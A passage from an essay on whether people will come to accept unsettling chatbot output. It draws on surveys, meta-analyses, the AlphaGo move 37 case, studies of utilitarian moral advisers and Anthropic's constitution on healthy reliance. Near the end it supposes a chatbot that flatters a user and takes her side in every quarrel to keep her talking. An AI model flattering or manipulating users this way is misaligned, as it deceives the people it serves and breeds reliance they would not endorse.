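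In the same passage, he also warns that current law has no backstop against total exposure. If regulators intervene only when the public complains, a company can wait for the complaints to stop. Waiting would be harmless if people stopped complaining because experience had shown their fears to be mistaken, but if they had merely given up, regulators would be taking their silence for consent.

### A change in what counts as wrong

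The four changes described so far do not change a person's moral ideas. She gets used to something, benefits from it, follows others or gives up, but she could still describe what the machine does in the same terms as before. A deeper change happens when those terms change. Philosophers call the ways technology alters moral beliefs and practices "technomoral change".

Technology can change people's moral views by giving them new options, which raise new moral questions. Before mechanical ventilators, doctors had no way to keep a patient's body functioning for long after the brain had stopped working. Once they could, somebody had to decide whether such a patient was alive. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra's classification of the ways technology changes morality, argues that moral concepts play a part in this change, and uses "brain death" as an example.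 People who accept the concept believe that a surgeon who removes such a patient's heart for a transplant is taking an organ from a dead donor, while people who reject it believe the surgeon is killing a patient.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. At present, a user may be disturbed when a chatbot greets her with "I missed you", because she considers it a lie. If people came to treat such phrases as conventions, like the "Dear" at the top of a letter, they would no longer count as lies. She could then accept the greeting without having to get used to being deceived.

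New concepts can create objections as well as remove them. A user who has learned the word "sycophancy" may start to notice and resent flattery that she used to enjoy. People can also broaden what they consider harmful. If chatbots stopped giving openly dangerous advice, people might begin to count mild flattery as harmful, and they could complain as often as before about much milder output.

The evidence here is mainly history and conceptual analysis. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster et al., 2022) examines four episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a noteworthy part, and finds that it contributed through several mechanisms. Cases like these show that technology can contribute to moral change. But researchers choose them knowing that the change took place, so the cases are a poor guide to how often people keep their old concepts and go on objecting.

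### Objections that may last

Some people object to a machine because it makes mistakes, and others because they think a person should do the job. Better performance can resolve only the first objection. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, call the second kind rule-based reasoning, because the person judges the act itself. In cost-benefit reasoning, people judge an act by its results.

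Mun and colleagues asked 197 people about ten possible uses of AI. Half considered AI in five professional jobs, and the rest considered five personal health uses. For each use, participants said whether it should be developed and whether they would use it. The percentages below come from the paper's average scores.

| Proposed AI | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
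| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical advice before a consultation | 67% | 62% |
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |

The same 100 people answered both questions about the AI teacher. More of them would use it than thought it should be developed, so at least five would use it without supporting its development. For the AI telemarketer, more people supported development than would use it, perhaps because they could see why a company would want one but did not want to talk to it.

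Rule-based reasoning was most common for the AI teacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%), the two uses that the fewest people wanted developed. For IT support and the nutrition planner, over 90% of the reasoning was about costs and benefits. One participant wrote of the AI teacher that "a human touch is 100% necessary". Evidence that children learned more from the software would not answer that objection, but it might weaken if people changed their minds about what a teacher is for.

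It is harder to tell how firmly people hold these rules. Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their decision. Participants said, for example, that AI could help assess eligibility for government benefits if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to someone else. But the survey asked everyone to complete a sentence about when they would change their minds, which encouraged them to think of something. It is also much easier to promise to reconsider in an imagined case than to reconsider in a real one.

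People who used generative AI more often were more accepting of proposed uses of AI. Each step up the frequency-of-use scale went with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share who thought a proposed use should be developed. Using AI may have weakened their objections, or people with fewer objections may have been readier to use it. A survey taken at one time can't show which. Participants who reported a better understanding of AI ethics were less accepting, so learning more about AI doesn't always make people more comfortable with it.

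People may also keep resisting moral decisions made by machines. In their review of earlier research, Geber and Stahel cite Bigman and Gray's work among studies in which people rejected algorithms in judgements of fairness. Other studies they cite found the same for hiring, health services and jokes. But they also cite Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found no clear overall difference between AI and humans in how much they influenced people's perceptions, attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

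Both findings can be true, because rejecting a machine's authority to decide is different from ignoring its opinion. In the experiments on moral dilemmas described earlier, people followed ChatGPT's advice about as readily as advice they thought came from a human expert. Someone may think it outrageous for software to decide who gets parole and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive her brother, because she believes the final decision is hers. Her objection to software deciding parole would do little to keep her from relying too much on the chatbot's advice.

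### Attitudes over time

Evidence on whether resistance is fading comes mainly from comparing older experiments with newer ones. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumer responses to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of people judging the alternative would rate it higher than the average rating for AI, compared with 50% if there were no resistance.

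Results vary widely around that average, and by their calculations a new experiment could plausibly find anything from strong resistance (d = −1.20) to a strong preference for AI (d = 0.78). Whether people resist AI therefore depends heavily on what it does and how researchers present it. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela works, reports that labels suggesting a physical body, such as "robot", provoke substantially stronger negative responses. How real the experience feels to participants also matters, so the results above from imagined recommendations and imagined AI teachers call for caution.

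Zehnle and colleagues describe resistance as "rapidly evolving", and Esade suggests that "the tide might be turning". But newer experiments could find less resistance without anyone having changed their mind. Suppose resistance to robots is always −0.5 and resistance to chatbots is always −0.1. If half of the early experiments are about robots and the rest are about chatbots, the average is −0.30. If only a fifth of the later ones are about robots, the average shrinks to −0.18, even though attitudes to each haven't changed. Researchers can adjust for such differences when they have recorded them, but experiments from different decades also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

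Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. In the survey by Suh and colleagues described earlier, dependence on AI rose while both positive and negative attitudes weakened, so the rise in dependence was not a sign of growing approval.

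## Whether people will accept outputs that unsettle them now

A chatbot can unsettle people by giving an answer that looks like a blunder, advising them about their marriage, recommending something they find immoral, or talking about its own feelings. Experience can show that some objections to such output were mistaken, but it is less relevant to other objections.

| Kind of output | Example | What could show that the objection was mistaken |
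|---|---|---|
| Strange but checkable | A move in a board game that looks like a blunder | Who wins |
| Intimate | Advice to leave a partner | How life turns out, though nobody sees how it would have gone otherwise |
| Contrary to the user's morals | Advice to kill one person to save five | Moral argument, but no measurement |
| Humanlike talk about the model itself | "I'm afraid of being switched off" | No agreed test |

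### Strange but checkable: the case of Go

In the board game Go, two players place black and white stones and compete to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, learned from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

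AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Lee spent 15 minutes considering his reply. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) notes that once the commentators got over their shock, they used words like "beautiful" and "creative" to describe the move.

Lee lost the game. The Future of Life Institute reported that he said afterwards he had never felt he was leading. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind and AlphaGo was surely creative.

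AlphaGo's win made this change possible. An account on Google Arts & Culture points out that anyone can play an original move by placing stones at random, so a move counts as creative only if it also works. When AlphaGo played move 37, the commentators couldn't tell whether it was brilliant or a blunder. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that in the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant 78th move, AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and Lee won. A viewer who had decided after the second game that AlphaGo always knew best would have taken that mistake for a good move.

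Winning a game is weak evidence that any one move in it was good. Suppose a commentator thinks there is a 5% chance that a move this odd is good. If he expects AlphaGo to win 90% of the time after a good move and 60% of the time after a bad one, the win should raise his estimate only to about 7%. The real commentators changed their minds much more than that, presumably because they could see how the stone affected the rest of the board. AlphaGo also went on to win the match four games to one.

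Professionals then changed how they played. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after his own move and after the move the program rated best. The less his own move fell short, the better his decision. If the two chances were, say, 48% and 51%, his move fell short by three percentage points.

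Scientific American reports that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also started to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had contributed less to good play, on average, than familiar ones, but afterwards they became associated with better decisions.

Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested for this and suggest that the programs led players to break with tradition and explore. They also measured improvement using a program of the kind that players had been studying, so imitation would count as improvement. This matters less in Go than elsewhere, because such programs reliably beat people. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, an earlier Go study, from 2020, makes the same case for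 using a superhuman program as an objective standard. It also reports that players' decisions seemed to improve when they could observe an AI's reasoning, which suggests that they learned more from seeing why a move worked than from being beaten by it.

Go players got an undisputed result within hours, and those who ignored what worked would lose to rivals who didn't. Some chatbot output can also be checked. If an LLM writes strange-looking code that passes thorough tests, a programmer has good reason to get over her distaste. People will probably come to accept a lot of output of this kind. Accepting strange answers that nobody has tested would be over-reliance, since an answer often looks wrong because it is wrong.

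### Intimate advice

Many people already accept intimate advice from chatbots, as the British survey and trial described earlier suggest.

The others may be disturbed more by the stakes than by the private subject. Mun and colleagues found that people accepted personal health uses of AI more readily than professional uses such as an AI lawyer, although health is a private matter. Among the health uses, acceptance fell as the risk rose. People who object mainly because a mistake would be serious could change their minds if they saw good results.

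But it is hard to tell whether advice about private life was good. Suppose that, a year after considering a separation, 70% of people who left their partners are glad they left and 70% of those who stayed are glad they stayed, whatever led them to their choice. A chatbot that chose its advice by tossing a coin would then satisfy 70% of the people who followed it, and many of them would recommend it to friends. Only a comparison of people who received opposite advice would show that the advice made no difference to their satisfaction. A single user can't make that comparison because she experiences the result of only one choice.

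This makes intimate advice the easiest of the four kinds to accept for bad reasons. A user can feel that a chatbot has proved itself, as AlphaGo did, even though she cannot know whether she would have been happier ignoring its advice.

### Advice that conflicts with the user's morals

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone equally. It can require acts that most people find repugnant, such as killing one person to save several. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom to test how people react to advisers who recommend such acts.

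In the first, 1,008 participants gave their opinions on two dilemmas. One possible dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. After giving each opinion, they read an adviser's recommendation and a one-sentence reason for it. Some participants saw only human experts and others only AI advisers, but the advice and reasons were the same.

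People trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones and were less willing to trust them on other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. The second study, with 1,030 participants, found the same and added dilemmas about helping. In one, a woman must choose between spending a week building houses for charity and spending it with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. The table shows what participants themselves thought was right.

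| Dilemma | Favoured the utilitarian option | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one person as the means of saving others | 42.3% | 45.7% |
| Saving several people, with one death as a side effect | 70.3% | 18.4% |
| Helping more strangers instead of someone close | 21.9% | 66.9% |

People distrusted utilitarian advisers, human or AI, in the first and last of these cases. Much of this distrust was disagreement. When Myers and Everett accounted for each participant's own opinion, the distrust disappeared in the dilemmas about helping but persisted in those about killing, where people trusted an adviser who refused to kill somewhat more than their own opinions would predict.

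In the second study, this extra penalty was larger for human advisers than for AI. Myers and Everett think an AI might therefore be useful for raising options that a person would hesitate to mention for fear of seeming callous.

People also gave the AI less credit for advice they liked. When they agreed with a human adviser, they expected to agree with him again on a different problem, but they expected this less when the adviser was an AI. The effect was small but appeared in both studies.

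If people learn from experience in the same way, this would slow acceptance without preventing it. In the learning model from the section on repeated use, if trust starts at 0.5 and the learning rate for a human adviser is 0.2, five pieces of agreeable advice raise trust to 0.84. With a rate of 0.1 for an AI, the same five raise it to 0.70, and the AI needs about 11 to reach 0.84. However, participants judged each adviser on a single piece of advice, so nobody has tested whether the gap closes like this.

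The last study asked 377 people about four advisers, without saying which were AI. The advisers responded to a dilemma in which a gunman will blow up an office and everyone in it unless one employee kills a colleague at random. One adviser always recommended the killing, even to save only five people, and another always opposed it. A third recommended it to save 1,000 people but not to save five. The fourth changed its answer only when the employee was a woman instead of a man.

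Participants most trusted the adviser who always opposed killing, although they agreed about equally with the one whose advice depended on the number of lives at stake. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the adviser who always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI. This suggests that people expect an AI to be utilitarian and distrust it for that reason.

A company that wants people to trust its chatbot could make the chatbot's advice less utilitarian. Myers and Everett warn that this might make the advice worse, because advice that people like isn't always good advice. This approach would also give users fewer chances to change their minds.

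Other results suggest that people might accept moral advice from AI. Participants still rated the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale, and Myers and Everett acknowledge that they did not test whether people would use such an adviser when given a real choice. In the experiments on moral persuasion described earlier, people followed ChatGPT's advice about as readily as that of a supposed human expert. People may therefore follow a moral adviser's recommendations even if they continue to distrust it.

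Their distrust may also weaken as AI gets a reputation for intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that people expected an AI to be more moral if they had read that it was more intelligent. Myers and Everett also caution that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system more moral.

A chatbot's manner can also affect how people judge it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that compared a warm chatbot with one that sounded competent. In serious situations, people credited the competent one with more moral agency, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice. If this finding holds, a developer might make disturbing advice easier to accept by changing the chatbot's tone, without improving the advice.

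Results can't settle moral objections the way they settled the argument about move 37. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends letting one patient die so that five others can have his organs. Even if the five recover as predicted, people who thought this was murder will still think so. To accept the recommendation, they would have to change their idea of what doctors owe a patient.

### Humanlike talk about the model itself

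Chatbots could also disturb people by writing about their own fears, wishes or experiences. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that Anthropic entertains the idea that its chatbot, Claude, might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Anthropic sets out these principles in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and which it uses in training. Anthropic writes in it that it is uncertain whether Claude is conscious, and that encouraging Claude to embrace some humanlike qualities may be desirable.

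A user who no longer minds a chatbot talking about its feelings might have come to believe it has them, or she might treat the talk as a convention or have stopped noticing it. If the chatbot has no feelings, the user who believes in them is mistaken, and a company could exploit her sympathy. If it does have feelings, users who treat the talk as a convention or no longer notice it are ignoring something that matters. A user's calm doesn't show whether her view is right, and no later event settles the question as the score does in Go.

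There is also little evidence that people are becoming calmer. Colombatto and colleagues questioned different people each time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's unease faded.

Developers also decide how much of this output people see. By default, Claude does not take on relationship personas, such as a user's girlfriend, but a business that builds a companion app on Claude can turn them on, within limits on honesty. People who enjoy such talk will then seek it out, and those who dislike it will seldom encounter it. Most companion-app users surveyed would therefore accept it even if nobody had changed their mind, while other people would be objecting to something they had not tried.

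### The argument from past acceptance

People who expect today's objections to fade often argue from history. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- **Premise 1:** People came to accept machine output that had once disturbed them, such as AlphaGo's move.
- **Premise 2:** The output that disturbs people now is similar in whatever made acceptance possible.
- **Conclusion:** People will probably come to accept it too.

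The Go example supports the first premise. It also shows that a strong reaction can be short-lived, since the commentators changed their minds during the match. But it supports the second premise only for output that people can check. Someone who thinks a machine shouldn't advise on killing has a different objection from someone who thinks a move will lose the game.

The examples are also biased, because people are more likely to remember the technologies they ended up using. Suppose 100 inventions disturbed people at first, and people later accepted 40 and rejected 60. If people today remember 90% of the accepted ones and 10% of the rejected ones, they can name 36 accepted inventions and 6 rejected ones. It will look as though people accept 86% of disturbing inventions, when the true figure is 40%.

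*Thinking about Life with AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, looks back at 1950s predictions about life in 2000. Some anticipated something like video calls. But a reader points out that the illustrations in one 1950 article also showed a housewife melting dirty plastic dishes in hot water and hosing down her waterproof living room. These ideas probably failed because they were impractical rather than disturbing, but they show how easily a list of past successes leaves out the failures.

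The same predictions also illustrate the opposite change, from acceptance to objection. The forecasters took it for granted that a housewife would do the cleaning in 2000, and they did not foresee how odd that assumption would look. Many people later came to object to a role that had hardly troubled the forecasters. An argument based only on objections that faded leaves out new ones like this.

People have a similar problem when they try to predict their own reactions. Someone asked whether she would ever let a chatbot advise her on her marriage may answer "never" or "I'd get used to it". Either way she is guessing, because her expectations and her society's will have changed by then. Surveys that ask people to imagine future uses of AI are a better guide to what disturbs them today than to what they will accept in ten years.

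Companies also remove output that disturbs people, so users may look more accepting than they are. ChatGPT, for example, no longer takes sides on the bridge dilemma. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and to leave out crude language and brutally harsh feedback unless a user asks for them. Suppose a chatbot could produce ten kinds of disturbing output and its developer removes the six that draw the most complaints. Users may later be comfortable with everything it writes, but they will have got used to only four kinds.

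### Whether acceptance would show that the output was acceptable

People might have been right to object to an output even if they later come to accept it. On one view, experience corrects prejudice. The commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake were wrong about the game, and they changed their minds when they saw what the move achieved. Someone who thinks all advice from a machine must be cold and useless could likewise learn that some of it helps.

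On another view, people adjust their preferences to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. A woman who faces a six-month wait for a therapist might talk to a chatbot every night and come to say she prefers it. She may have discovered that it suits her, or she may have lowered her expectations to avoid disappointment.

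One test is to offer her the therapist. If she tries a few sessions and still prefers the chatbot, her preference isn't due to a lack of choice. A second test is to ask what she learned that changed her mind. The commentators could point to a stone on the board, while someone whose preference has merely adapted may be able to say only that she is used to the chatbot. Either test can give the wrong answer, because a nervous person may dislike therapy at first even if it would do her more good, and people can invent reasons afterwards.

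People can also come to reject AI advice because they have adapted to not having it. A man whose employer forbids chatbots may decide that their advice is worthless, which spares him from feeling left out. His objection deserves as much scrutiny as a user's enthusiasm.

#### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection", a standard that could also separate good acceptance from bad. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on Claude is fine. If she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should respond differently. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources.

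This standard has an advantage over counting users or complaints because it depends on what each person wants from her life. It also allows for people regretting what they happily do every day. Anthropic notes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

Using a chatbot can change what a person endorses. Suppose a woman starts asking one how to handle every quarrel with her sister. Before she began, she would have called this pathetic. Two years later she has had little practice at settling a quarrel alone, and on reflection she endorses the habit, partly because she can't imagine managing without it. Judging her reliance by whether she endorses it on reflection would therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on when she reflects.

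Her earlier judgement was more independent, but she made it without knowing what the advice was like. If people were right to accept only what they would have endorsed beforehand, a Go professional who scorned AlphaGo's style in 2015 would have been wrong to adopt it later. Her later judgement is better informed but less independent. She could get some of both advantages by going without the chatbot for a month before deciding. She would learn whether she can still cope alone and have recent experience of living both with and without it.

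Anthropic adds the condition that people's trust in AI should depend on whether it is warranted, as when someone relies on an encyclopedia because she has good reason to expect it to be accurate. It also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on learning of it. If the woman found out that the chatbot had taken her side in every quarrel because agreement kept her talking, she might withdraw her endorsement. An endorsement means more if the person would still give it after such a discovery.

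Neither condition removes the problem. People can adjust their trust to an AI's reliability only where someone can measure it, which is possible for facts and for Go but much harder for advice about a sister. People can also get used to manipulation. If users came to expect flattery from chatbots and stopped minding it, the flattery would continue, but they would lose the warning sign of being upset when they learned about it.

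Anthropic also wants Claude to help people "reflect in ways they would endorse". This makes the standard partly circular, because Claude would help shape the reflection people use to judge their reliance on it. Anthropic profits when people use Claude, so it has a financial stake in what they conclude.

A defender could reply that nobody reflects from a neutral position. Parents, friends and teachers shape the standards by which people later judge them, and most people would still say that someone can rightly endorse a good upbringing. But a child usually grows up among several adults who disagree, and can later compare what they taught. A user who discusses her doubts about a chatbot only with that chatbot cannot make that comparison. Her endorsement would be better evidence if she had also talked to people who knew her before she started using it, including the sister she has been quarrelling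 with.
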